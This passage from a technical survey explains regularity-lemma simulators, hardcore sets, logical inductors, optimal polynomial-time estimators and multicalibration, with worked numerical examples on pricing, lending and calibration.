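| b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.165 | 0.175 |
| a | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.135 | 0.15 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 0.1 |

The final simulator assigns only 0.4 to the case where g is certainly 1. It passes the tests because its errors of 0.2 in the opposite direction partly cancel that shortfall in every average the tests can compute.

Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan had used the same argument without the cut-off. Trevisan and colleagues, in the 2009 version of their paper, cut off only the running total instead of each new h. This makes h a single weighted sum of tests, limited to the permitted range, but the proof needs an extra term to track how far the total overshoots. They also gave a minimax proof, which produces a larger simulator of about 1/ε⁴ tests.

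Since g may be a random function, h cannot generally be close to it. The lemma guarantees only that the tests cannot distinguish the inputs where h is too high from those where it is too low. Still, if g takes only the values 0 and 1, no function in the class can have much less than half the simulator's average error. The simulator's error can be nearly twice that of another function in the class. For the random function with 90 percent 1s, the simulator h(x) = 0.9 is off by 0.1 on the 1s and by 0.9 on the 0s, so its average error is 0.18, while the constant 1 has an average error of 0.1. But the constant 1 fails the simplest test, because it is too high by 0.1 on average.

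### From the simulator to the hardcore set

The regularity lemma gives a second proof of the hardcore lemma. Suppose g is δ-hard for circuits of size s. Let the tests be all circuits of a much smaller size s′, and let h be a simulator that passes them with ε = 2γδ. If s′ is small enough, h is a circuit of size less than s.

Each input x gets weight |g(x) − h(x)|, so inputs count more where the simulator is further off. These weights average at least δ. To see this, consider a rule that picks a threshold t uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and answers 1 whenever h(x) ≥ t. It answers 1 with probability h(x), so it is wrong with probability |g(x) − h(x)|. Some fixed threshold does at least as well as a random one, and the rule with that threshold is a circuit of size at most s, which must err on at least a fraction δ of inputs.

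Now let f be a circuit of size s′ that tries to guess g on the weighted inputs. Where g is 1, the difference g − h is positive or zero, and where g is 0, it is negative or zero. A correct guess of g is therefore also a correct guess of the direction of the simulator's error. In symbols, the total weight on which f is right averages

½ E|g − h| + ½ E[ (2f − 1)(g − h) ].

The function 2f − 1 takes the values 1 and −1, so it is one of the tests, and the second term is at most γδ. Dividing by E|g − h|, which is at least δ, shows that f agrees with g on at most a fraction ½ + γ of the weighted inputs. A circuit that predicted g more accurately than this would therefore give a test that distinguishes g from the simulator.

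For the random function with 90 percent 1s, the simulator 0.9 gives each 1 a weight of 0.1 and each 0 a weight of 0.9. Both groups then have the same total weight, so guessing 1 every time is no better than a coin flip. Including each input with a probability equal to its weight turns the weights into an actual set. Holenstein shows that, with high probability, small circuits perform about as well on this set as on the weighted inputs.

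This proof is short, but its bounds are weaker. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, ε is 0.002 and the simulator may need 250,000 tests. The proof also guarantees a density of only δ. Casacuberta and colleagues later recovered Holenstein's 2δ from a stronger lemma based on multicalibration.

### Primes and graphs

The dense model theorem came out of work on prime numbers. Ben Green and Terence Tao proved that the primes contain evenly spaced sequences of any length, such as 5, 11, 17, 23, 29. Endre Szemerédi had shown this for every set that contains a positive fraction of the whole numbers. The primes are too sparse for his theorem, but they make up a positive fraction of a larger set that the relevant tests cannot distinguish from a random set. Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues (2008), in *Dense Subsets of Pseudorandom Sets*, state the general theorem, due to Green, Tao and Tamar Ziegler. If R is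 a pseudorandom subset of X, and D contains a fraction δ of R, then some set M contains about a fraction δ of X, and the tests cannot distinguish D from M. For example, if R contains a million of the first billion numbers and D contains 100,000 of those, M contains about 100 million. To derive this from the regularity lemma, let g be 1 on D and 0 on the rest of R, and build a simulator h using averages over R alone. Because h is a formula made of tests, it also gives a value to every member of X outside R. It is simple enough that its average over X is close to its average over R, which is δ. Choosing members of X with probability proportional to h(x) then gives the model M. The original proof repeatedly divided X into smaller pieces, and the complexity of M grew exponentially with 1/ε. With the simulator, it grows only as a power of 1/ε.

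In graph theory, the lemma gives a short description of any graph. The cases are pairs of vertices, and g is 1 if an edge joins the pair. For every two separate groups of vertices, there is a test that is 1 on the pairs joining one group to the other. The simulator h is then a graph with fractional edges. Between any two groups, its total weight differs from the true number of edges by at most a fraction ε of all pairs. This is the weak regularity lemma that Frieze and Kannan published in 1999. With ε = 0.1, a hundred tests are enough for a graph of any size. The groups in those tests divide the vertices into at most 2²⁰⁰ parts, and h is constant between any two parts. Szemerédi's older regularity lemma is stronger. It guarantees that the edges between most pairs of parts are evenly spread, even among fairly small subsets of the parts. Dwork and Tankala note in *Efficient and Private Property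 Testing via Indistinguishability* (2026) that the known bound on the number of parts is then a tower 2^2^2^…, whose height grows as a power of 1/ε.

### Why the simulator is larger than its tests

With ε = 0.1, the simulator may combine 100 tests, which makes it about 100 times as large as any of them. The extra size need not reflect any information about g beyond what the tests can detect, because the algorithm only adds corrections for errors that the tests detect. A predictor can therefore be much larger than its tests and pass them all, yet still miss every pattern they can't detect.

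Trevisan and colleagues would have preferred a simulator of fixed polynomial size that passes all polynomial-time tests, including ones larger than itself, but they showed that this is impossible in general. For any size S, there is a function g with values 1 and −1 that no circuit of size S can predict well, but that a circuit somewhat more than n times as large can compute. A random member of a suitable family of hash functions has this property. If h is a simulator of g with size S, then g itself can serve as the test. The average of g(x)g(x) is 1, but the average of g(x)h(x) is at most 0.1, because otherwise h would predict g too well, so the test has an advantage of at least 0.9.

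A pseudorandom generator can withstand tests that run longer than it does, but it only has to imitate coin flips, whereas a simulator has to imitate an arbitrary function g. In *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023) conclude that prediction has no counterpart to such a generator, because no small predictor can pass all polynomial-size tests for every g. The impossibility proof fixes the size of the tests before choosing g. In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) get around it by letting that size depend on g.

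## Prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit, from 2016

The functions in the hardcore lemma have fixed values that small circuits cannot compute. Similarly, a theorem is true whether or not anyone has had time to prove it. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagines a friend who sees the number 7614829 on a passing car and offers ten-to-one odds that it is not prime. About 6 percent of numbers of that size are prime. Anyone can check that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide this one, which raises the probability that it is prime to about 22 percent. The bet is worth taking if that probability is above 1 in 11, so a person who cannot factor the number in their head should accept, even though they will lose because 7614829 is 271 × 28099.

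The laws of probability do not allow an answer of 22 percent to a question about the digits of π. If A implies B, a coherent reasoner must give B at least the probability of A. Every true statement about the digits of π follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure of it as of the axioms. Such a reasoner would already know every theorem, a difficulty I. J. Good had recognised by 1950.

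In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues weakened the demand for coherence, requiring only that a reasoner avoid unlimited losses to traders whose programs run in polynomial time.

### Markets, traders and exploitation

An imaginary market runs forever and each day sets a price between 0 and 1 dollar for every statement in a formal language. A share in a statement is worth 1 dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 0.3 amounts to a probability of 30 percent. Over the same days, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved statements. On day n, for instance, the list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The aim is to set prices that predict which statements the prover will later prove.

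A trader is a program that issues orders on each day n, using time at most polynomial in n. An order gives the number of shares to buy or sell as a function of the prices so far, including that day's. The function must be continuous, so a small enough change in a price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

Some shares take centuries to pay out and others never do, so the definition needs a way to value shares that have not paid out. A world is an assignment of true or false to every statement. It is plausible on day n if it agrees with everything on the prover's list and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly, though it may contradict arithmetic in ways the prover has not yet discovered. A trader's plausible net worth is their cash plus the value of their shares in some plausible world. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and all plausible worlds, have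 a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

A trader can profit without any share paying out. Suppose the prover shows that at least one of two statements is true but can never prove either one. A trader who bought ten shares of each, at 20 and 30 cents a share, paid 5 dollars for shares that are now worth at least 10 dollars in every plausible world.

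The lower limit matters when proofs are slow. Suppose a new statement goes on sale every day at 30 cents a share, 60 percent of these statements prove true in no detectable pattern, and the prover settles the n-th one on day 10n. By day 1,000, a trader who buys one share a day has paid 300 dollars and received 60 dollars from the first hundred statements. The other 900 might all be false, so the trader's lowest plausible net worth is −240 dollars. It reaches −240,000 dollars by day 1,000,000 and keeps falling without limit, so this trader does not exploit the market, despite an average profit of 30 cents a share.

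A more patient trader waits for each share to settle before buying the next, and so buys on days 1, 10, 100 and so on. Only 30 cents is ever at stake on an unsettled share, and the average profit is

0.6 × 0.70 − 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.30 dollars.

The patient trader's net worth is therefore bounded below and grows without bound, which counts as exploitation, so a logical inductor cannot keep offering these statements at 0.3. But the patient trader needs until about day 10¹⁰⁰ to make 30 dollars, and the criterion sets no deadline for the price to change.

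### Finding the prices

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues does for a whole list of prices what defensive forecasting does for one forecast.

1. List all polynomial-time traders, running each program against a clock as in the construction of nᵏ-random sequences.
2. Cap their losses. Make copies of each trader with budgets of 1 dollar, 2 dollars, 3 dollars and so on. A copy scales down any order that could take its losses beyond its budget in some plausible world. All the budgets are necessary because nobody knows in advance how much a successful trader will have to risk.
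3. Combine the copies into one firm, giving the copy of trader k with budget b a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The weighted budgets add up to 2 dollars, so the firm can never lose more than that. If any copy had unlimited gains, the firm would too.
4. Choose prices at which the firm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever statements are true. Its gains over all days then stay below 1 dollar. The firm does not exploit the market, so no trader on the list does.

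The fourth step relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Any list of prices can be adjusted by adding to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at those prices, or subtracting the number it would sell, and then cutting off the results at 0 and 1. Because the firm's orders vary continuously with the prices, the theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. At those prices the firm buys only shares priced at a dollar and sells only shares priced at zero, so it cannot profit. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one close enough to such a list.

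Suppose the firm has two traders and there is one statement, with price p. The first trader has weight 1/2 and orders 0.7 − p shares, and the second has weight 1/4 and orders 0.2 − p. The firm's total order is 0.4 − 0.75p, which is zero at a price of about 0.53. At that price, the first trader buys exactly what the second sells, and whichever is right gains what the other loses. A trader that has gained money can place larger orders later, which gives it more influence on the price.

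Without continuity, there might be no suitable price. The statement "on day n, the price of this statement is below 0.5" behaves like the weather in Dawid's counterexample, so orders that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5 would not balance at any price. With continuous orders, the prices of such statements approach 0.5, and no trader can work out in time which side of 0.5 they will fall on.

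### What the prices learn

Several theorems follow from the criterion alone, so they hold for any logical inductor, however it computes its prices. Most of the proofs describe a trader that would get rich if the theorem were false.

One theorem concerns statements that a program can write down quickly but that take a long time to settle. A sequence of such statements is pseudorandom with frequency q if the weighted fraction that are true approaches q for every weighting computable by a polynomial-time program that can use the market's prices. The weights must add up to infinity and depend continuously on the prices. For such a sequence, the price of the n-th statement on day n approaches q.

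Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with the digits of π. Their n-th statement is that a certain digit is a 7, and the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody could compute the digit by day n. If no permitted reweighting can pick out the 7s, the price of the n-th statement on day n approaches 0.1 as n grows. When the prover eventually settles a statement, its price goes to 0 or 1.

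To see why the theorem holds, let q be 0.6 and suppose the price were below 0.4 on infinitely many days. The following trader would exploit the market.

1. Buy a full share at prices below 0.4, none at prices above 0.5, and a proportionate fraction in between. This keeps the orders continuous.
2. Like the patient trader, never hold more than one unsettled share in total. Checking whether the prover has settled a statement may take too long, so run the check in the background and treat the share as unsettled until it finishes.
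3. The prover settles every one of these statements eventually, so the trader can always buy again, and the purchases add up to infinitely many shares. The purchases are then a permitted reweighting, so 60 percent of the shares pay out.
4. Each share costs at most 50 cents and yields 60 cents on average. At most one share is unsettled at any time, so the trader's net worth grows without limit in every plausible world.

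A similar trader sells if the price is too high. When q is 1, the theorem covers sequences in which every statement is provable. The price of the nth statement on day n approaches 1 as n grows, even if the delay before each proof arrives keeps growing. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy began to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

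The prices are also calibrated, in a limited sense. Take the statements that cost about 80 cents on their own day. If the fraction of them that are true settles down at all, it settles at about 80 percent. More generally, let pᵢ be the price of the i-th statement on day i, let yᵢ be 1 if it is true and 0 if not, and let wᵢ be any permitted weights. The weighted average error

Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

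comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and if it has a limit, the limit is zero. Apart from the sign, this is a test's advantage with days in place of cases.

Another group of theorems concerns the market's prices for statements about its own later prices. Today's price for a statement is close to its expected later price, as computed from today's prices. Conditional on the statement's later price exceeding 0.95, today's prices imply a probability of at least about 0.95 that it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues call this self-trust. The 0.95 cutoff has to be slightly blurred, because self-referential statements like the one above would otherwise be exceptions. Today's prices therefore cannot be used to predict the direction of the market's later corrections, which makes the market roughly efficient relative to itself, in Yudkowsky's sense.

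### Slow feedback and unlimited delay

The average error need not have a limit. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence of statements in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in a cluster are all true if a certain distant digit of π is even, and all false if it is odd. Nobody can compute the digit before the cluster ends, so the sensible price is 0.5 throughout, and the prices do approach 0.5 if the digits are unpredictable.

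The record still looks bad. The seventh cluster has a million statements, and the first six have 111,111 between them. If the seventh is true, at least 90 percent of all the statements so far are true when it ends. If the eighth is then false, the figure falls to 10 percent or less. The average error keeps swinging between about −0.4 and 0.4 without settling at zero. It is guaranteed to converge to zero only for weights that select statements far enough apart for a polynomial-time program to learn each answer before the next price is due. A large average error in a record with slow feedback therefore doesn't show that the prices were unreasonable.

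A good record over any finite number of days cannot show whether a market meets the criterion, because changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market is a logical inductor. A logical inductor would remain one even if someone set all its prices to zero on day 23, or for the first million years.

No one can compute how long to wait, either. Suppose a program could compute, for every theorem and every ε, a day after which the theorem's price stays above 1 − ε. Another program could then decide whether any statement is a theorem. It would search simultaneously for a proof and for a day on which the price is too low for a theorem. One of the searches must succeed, because the price of a statement with no proof settles below 1. (If it approached 1, a trader could bet against the statement at ever lower cost, risking 1 dollar in total for unlimited possible gains.) But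 no program can decide which statements are theorems of arithmetic, so the first program cannot exist.

A logical inductor also has to run longer than its traders. If a polynomial-time program could compute the prices, a trader could use it to find in advance the exact price of the statement "on day n, the price of this statement is below 0.5". The trader would then know whether the statement was true, and could place a fixed order to buy or sell it at a profit of at least 50 cents. The continuity requirement doesn't prevent this, because a fixed order does not depend on the announced price. The published algorithm is far slower than this argument requires. It tries one list of prices after another, checking each against every combination of truth values for the statements being traded. With 30 statements, there are about a billion combinations.

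*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory also puts no upper bound on what a reasoner with limited computing power can achieve and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a particular task needs. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues concede that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs is not very transparent.

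### Estimators whose errors no fast program can predict

Kosoy's theory covers fewer questions. It concerns questions drawn at random from a known source, such as whether a random number with k digits is prime. Let f(x) be the answer to question x, either 0 or 1, and let P(x) be the estimate of a polynomial-time program. P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if no other polynomial-time program has a noticeably smaller average squared error. Kosoy also defines a second kind of estimator, whose errors are uncorrelated with every polynomial-time function S:

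| E[ S(x) (f(x) − P(x)) ] | ≤ ε.

This is the requirement to pass a class of tests, except that here the predictor and the tests all run in polynomial time.

Kosoy proves that each kind of estimator is also of the other kind, with some loss in the size of the error. Suppose a function S with values between −1 and 1 has a correlation of c with the errors. Adding cS to P then lowers the squared error by at least c², by the same calculation as in the regularity lemma. So if no fast program can improve the squared error by more than 0.0001, no fast test has an advantage above 0.01. In the other direction, the squared error of a rival Q is

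E[(Q − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] + 2E[(Q − P)(P − f)] + E[(Q − P)²].

Q − P is a fast function, so the middle term is at least −2ε, and Q can improve on P by at most 2ε. The 0.8 predictor in the exclusive-or example had a small squared error and still failed the simplest test. Kosoy's result shows that a predictor cannot fail this way if its squared error is close to the lowest that fast programs can reach.

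Two estimators that pass must also nearly agree. Because their difference P₁ − P₂ is a fast function, it is almost uncorrelated with the errors of both, so the average of (P₁ − P₂)² is at most 2ε. Both may still be far from the answers. If f is a hard-core bit, for example, the constant 1/2 is an optimal estimator.

Trevisan and colleagues had shown that no simulator of fixed polynomial size can pass all polynomial-time tests for every function. Kosoy avoids this obstacle by defining small errors so that the gain from any polynomial increase in running time counts as small. This is possible because the squared error cannot fall below zero, so repeated increases cannot keep reducing it noticeably. With this definition, every problem has an optimal estimator if the estimator receives a short advice string for each question size, in effect the best short program for that size. The advice may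 be very slow or even impossible to compute.

An optimal estimator needs no advice if some fast program can generate random questions together with their answers, or with unbiased guesses. The estimator tests all short programs on a sample of these questions and uses the one with the smallest squared error. Some problems have no optimal estimator without advice. If the answer depends only on the size of the question, another estimator could be given it as a single bit of advice, and Kosoy shows that an optimal estimator has to match the accuracy of such estimators. It would therefore have to be essentially perfect, which is impossible without advice if no fast program can compute the answers.

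Paul Christiano, who objected to the definition of efficiency on Arbital, and his co-authors study heuristic estimators in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024). A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression and a set of informal arguments about it, and returns a best guess. One proposed requirement, iterated estimation, is that the estimator's current estimate of what it will guess after seeing more arguments should equal its current guess. For example, the number on the car has a 6 percent chance of being prime before any checks. Of every 15 numbers, 4 have no factor of 2, 3 or 5. If the number is one of these, the chance rises to 22.5 percent, and otherwise it falls to almost zero, so the weighted average is still 6 percent.

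A second requirement, error orthogonality, is that the error of a guess should be uncorrelated, by the estimator's own estimate, with any guess it could have made from some of the same arguments. Kosoy's condition looks similar but uses the correct answers to assess errors, not the estimator's own estimates. An estimator that returned zero for every expression would meet both requirements, so meeting them does not guarantee accuracy without further conditions.

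### From beliefs to choices

All these guarantees concern beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm does not make decisions, even about which statements to evaluate next. Someone who wanted a better price for one conjecture could not direct the market's computation towards it.

The prover settles a statement regardless of its price, but a person who chooses one option usually never learns what reward the others would have given. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, therefore require an agent to test hypotheses by acting on their recommendations. In each round the agent faces a set of options, picks one, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a rule that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward. The class of hypotheses might contain every such rule computable within some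 time limit.

The agent must meet two conditions. In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average. And if the reward promised by a hypothesis infinitely often exceeds the agent's own estimate, the agent must justify rejecting that hypothesis by following its recommendation on infinitely many occasions and finding that the rewards fall short of those promised by a total that grows without limit.

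Suppose each round offers a choice between a sure reward of 0.6 and a distant binary digit of π, which pays 0 or 1. Standard decision theory only advises computing the digit. One hypothesis recommends the sure reward and promises 0.6. This promise is always accurate, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least 0.6. By the first condition, its average reward must also be at least 0.6. If the agent can't predict the digits, it can do this only by taking the sure reward in almost every round.

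Suppose the sure reward is 0.4 and a hypothesis recommends betting on the digit, promising a reward of 0.49. The bet pays 0.5 on average, so testing this hypothesis never gives the agent grounds to reject it. Hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on push the agent's estimate up to 0.5, and the agent must learn to bet on the digit.

The conditions also handle choices whose payoffs depend on a prediction of what the agent will do. Suppose one option pays 0.5 for certain, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical facts would know its own choice in advance and prefer the other option, which is a contradiction. An agent that meets the two conditions learns to take the 0.5. A hypothesis that predicts a payoff of 1 for the other option is wrong every time the agent tries that option, and the agent can make these trials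 rare enough that the average loss from them goes to zero.

When two such agents repeatedly play a game against each other, they can settle on any pattern of play that gives each at least what it could secure alone. These patterns include lasting cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

Like those for prices, these guarantees hold only in the limit, so an agent may choose badly for any finite number of rounds. They also cover only the reward of the current round, so the theory does not require an agent to give up 0.1 in one round to have better options in the next.

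## Multicalibration, from 2018

A logical inductor may misprice statements for an arbitrarily long, though finite, time, but a hospital or a bank has to make predictions now from finite records and consider who bears the errors. In an example from Collina and colleagues, half of a hospital's patients develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the rate is 80 percent among women and 20 percent among men. A predictor that gives every patient a probability of 0.5 is calibrated, but on average it is 0.3 too low for women and 0.3 too high for men.

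Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) proposed a stronger condition as a definition of fairness. Their paper, *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, was published in 2018 as *Multicalibration*. They imagine a bank whose learning algorithm finds that people in a disadvantaged community rarely repay loans. The algorithm concentrates on other customers, who offer more profit, and gives everyone in the community the same low probability of repaying. These predictions match the community's average repayment rate, so they are calibrated within the community, but its creditworthy members can't get a loan.

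Calibration within smaller groups would protect the people in them, but the groups cannot be arbitrarily small. Suppose an auditor waits for the outcomes and then points to a set of people who did better than predicted. The learning algorithm may have missed a pattern, or these people may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues settle such disputes by limiting computation. They require the predictor to be calibrated on every group that some procedure in a stated class could have picked out from the recorded data. For example, if the class covers every combination of values for four attributes, 50 yes-or-no attributes produce about 3.7 million overlapping groups.

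Other definitions of fairness compare people who had the same outcome. One, called balance, requires that those who repaid received the same average prediction in every group. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues object with an example about rain. A forecaster gives city A an 80 percent chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20 percent chance, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts were accurate, but A's dry days received a forecast of 80 percent and B's only 20 percent. The mayor of A could complain that the forecaster treated the city's dry days unfairly, although nobody could have identified those days in advance.

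Multicalibration addresses only the errors that arise in learning from the data. If past discrimination lowered a group's incomes, its members' true probabilities of repayment may be lower too, and accurate predictions will reflect that. If the records contain nothing except membership in the group, no procedure can identify its creditworthy members.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Let C be a collection of groups and α a tolerance. A predictor p is multiaccurate if, for every group S in C,

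| E[ y − p(x) | x in S ] | ≤ α.

It is multicalibrated if, for every group S in C and every prediction value v,

| E[ y − v | x in S and p(x) = v ] | ≤ α.

The full definition of multicalibration exempts up to a fraction α of each group, because a sample provides little information about a prediction value that few people receive. Multiaccuracy and multicalibration both require the predictor to pass a class of tests. A multiaccuracy test gives weight 1 to members of a group and 0 to everyone else, while the weight in a multicalibration test may also depend on the prediction.

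The following 200 borrowers show the difference.

| Group | Prediction | Borrowers | Number who repay | Fraction who repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |
| A | 0.7 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 50 | 20 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.7 | 50 | 30 | 0.6 |

In each group, the average prediction is 0.5 and half the borrowers repay, so the predictor is multiaccurate with zero error. It is also calibrated overall, since 30 of the 100 borrowers with prediction 0.3 repay, as do 70 of the 100 with prediction 0.7. But it is not multicalibrated for any α below 0.1, because its predictions are too close to 0.5 in group A and too far from 0.5 in group B.

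### Correcting one group at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration is always achievable by giving an algorithm that produces it.

1. Start by predicting 1/2 for every case, or start from an existing predictor.
2. Search for a group S and a prediction value v such that enough members of S receive v and their outcomes differ from v by more than α on average.
3. If there is no such pair, stop. Otherwise shift those members' predictions by the gap, cut off the results at 0 and 1, and return to step 2.

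For example, only 20 percent of the 50 borrowers in group A with prediction 0.3 repay, so the algorithm lowers their predictions to 0.2. This reduces their total squared error from 10 × 0.7² + 40 × 0.3² = 8.5 to 10 × 0.8² + 40 × 0.2² = 8.0. The decrease of 0.5 equals the number of borrowers times the square of the shift, 50 × 0.1².

When groups overlap, correcting the predictor for one group can spoil its calibration on another, so the algorithm may have to return to the same people many times. The process must end, because each correction lowers the squared error, as in the regularity lemma. The number of corrections is at most about 1/(α⁴γ), where γ is the fraction of the population in the smallest group, however many groups there are. With α and γ both 0.1, that is 100,000, ignoring constant factors. The final predictor applies the corrections in order, so its size depends on the number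 of corrections and the difficulty of checking group membership.

The algorithm has to estimate the gaps from a sample, which causes a problem that the regularity lemma avoids. The set of people who currently receive 0.3 depends on earlier corrections made using the same sample, so an average over that set may reflect chance features of the sample. Drawing new data for every correction would solve the problem but would require much more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead restrict what the algorithm learns from the sample. It submits its current guess for a group's average and receives a new estimate only if the guess is far off. Random noise in the replies ensures that no single person's record affects them much. This property, known as differential privacy, makes the estimates valid for new people as well.

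A bank that already has an accurate neural network can use it as the starting point. The table above needs four corrections, each moving 50 predictions by 0.1, and together they reduce the mean squared error from 0.21 to 0.20. This reduction of 0.01 equals the mean squared change in the predictions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that this holds in general, apart from a loss of a few times α, if the collection also includes the groups of people to whom the original predictor gave similar values. Multicalibration therefore need not reduce accuracy by much, and if it changes the predictions substantially, they become more accurate.

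### Why an audit can miss a fault

The search in step 2 takes the most computation. Checking the groups one by one takes time proportional to their number, which may be enormous. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that searching faster amounts to solving a known problem, weak agnostic learning. A weak agnostic learner receives cases with labels between −1 and 1. If some function in a given class correlates noticeably with the labels, the learner must return a function whose correlation with them is at least some smaller positive amount. The returned function need not belong to the class.

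To search for a violated test, an auditor can take the cases with predictions near v and label each one with its error. If the predictions are too low for some group, membership in the group correlates with these labels, so the learner returns a function that can be used to improve the predictions. Conversely, someone who can train multicalibrated predictors can train one on any set of labels and use the sign of its predictions as the learner's answer.

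Weak agnostic learning is hard for many classes. For example, suppose the collection contains one random-looking group for each 128-bit key of a cryptographic rule, and the outcome occurs exactly in the group for one secret key. The constant prediction of 1/2 then passes every efficient audit, as with a pseudorandom generator, although anyone with the key could show that the prediction is wrong from a few dozen cases. A limited auditor's failure to find a gap is therefore weaker evidence than a proof that no group in the collection has one.

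Measuring the size of the fault can be even harder. Okoroafor uses a now common measure called the multicalibration error. Each group's total is the sum, over all prediction values, of the gap at that value times the fraction of the population that belongs to the group and receives that value. The multicalibration error is the largest total for any group in the collection. For the borrowers above it is 0.05, because each group has a gap of 0.1 at two values and each combination of group and value covers a quarter of the population.

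Okoroafor assumes that the class has a fast fitting procedure, which finds the group that best matches any given list of positive and negative weights. But the gaps in a group may have different signs at different prediction values, as they do in group A. If the signs are fixed, one fit finds the worst group, but a predictor with 20 values has about a million possible choices of signs, and one with 100 values has about 10³⁰. Okoroafor proved that for some classes with a very fast fitting procedure, estimating the error even to within a small constant factor is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for doing so would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The proof encodes the problem of dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between the sides. Each point becomes a prediction value, and the sign at that value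 shows which side the point is on.

For the same classes, a fast algorithm can learn a multicalibrated predictor. It chooses each forecast so that a combination of tests has no expected gain, as in defensive forecasting, and a proof bounds the resulting error, so no one has to measure it. A company could therefore train a predictor and know that it is multicalibrated, while a regulator who received only the predictor would have no fast way to determine its error. Given enough data, though, the regulator could use fewer than 400 fits to estimate the error of a predictor with 100 values to within a factor of about 10.

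Swap multicalibration error is stricter than ordinary multicalibration error but easier to compute. It finds the group with the largest gap separately for each prediction value and adds up those gaps, so two fits per value are enough to compute it. It can exceed the ordinary error by a factor as large as the number of prediction values.

### A million examples instead of ten thousand

Calibration alone takes only about 1/ε² examples, because a predictor that always gives the overall rate is calibrated, and that many examples are enough to estimate the rate to within ε. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proved that about 1/ε³ examples are necessary and sufficient for multicalibration. At ε = 0.01, calibration takes roughly ten thousand examples and multicalibration roughly a million, ignoring logarithmic factors. By the same measure of error, the guarantee for the original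 2018 algorithm requires about 1/ε⁷, or 10¹⁴.

The proof that fewer examples are not enough uses about 1/ε equally common kinds of case, ordered so that the true probability rises in small steps. A hidden bit for each kind then moves its probability up or down by roughly ε.

1. Because the true probabilities rise, any prediction v is too high for the cases before some point on the line and too low for the cases after it.
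2. A test that changes sign at that point would therefore detect all the errors at v without letting any of them cancel. The proof constructs a small collection of groups whose combinations approximate every such test. The number of groups grows only as a power of log(1/ε).
3. A predictor that is multicalibrated on these groups must therefore be close to the true probabilities on average, close enough to reveal the secret bits.
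4. Distinguishing two probabilities that differ by ε takes about 1/ε² observations. With 1/ε positions to learn, the total is about 1/ε³.

At ε = 0.01, about 100 positions need 10,000 observations each. In this construction, the weak tests force the predictor towards the true probabilities, which they cannot do in general. This works here because the probabilities follow a simple order that the groups were designed to match.

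The larger requirement applies only if the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. With a fixed number k of groups, their overlaps divide the population into at most 2ᵏ cells, and a predictor can give each cell its observed rate. This takes about 2ᵏ/ε² examples. Three groups make up to eight cells, which require about 80,000 examples at ε = 0.01. Ten groups can make 1,024 cells, which would require about ten million examples, more than the general method needs.

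When an adversary chooses the outcomes one at a time, multicalibration needs about as many rounds as it needs examples from a fixed source. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), Natalie Collina and three colleagues proved that the total error over T rounds must grow about as fast as T^(2/3). The improvement that Dagan and colleagues found for calibration is therefore impossible for multicalibration.

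### Fixing the random choices

The first algorithms to need only 1/ε³ examples produced randomized predictors, which draw a new prediction each time from a distribution that depends on the case. Two identical patients could therefore receive different risk scores, and an audit would be hard to reproduce. In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) asked whether one could make all the random choices in advance.

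They give an example in which this fails. Two kinds of case are equally common, and the outcome never occurs in the first kind and always occurs in the second. For the first kind, the predictor gives 1/3 with probability 2/3, and otherwise gives 2/3. For the second kind, it gives 2/3 with probability 2/3, and otherwise gives 1/3. Of the cases that receive 1/3, one-third are of the second kind, so the outcome occurs in one-third of them. Similarly, the outcome occurs in two-thirds of the cases that receive 2/3, so the randomized predictor is perfectly calibrated. But if each kind of case permanently receives one of the two values, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

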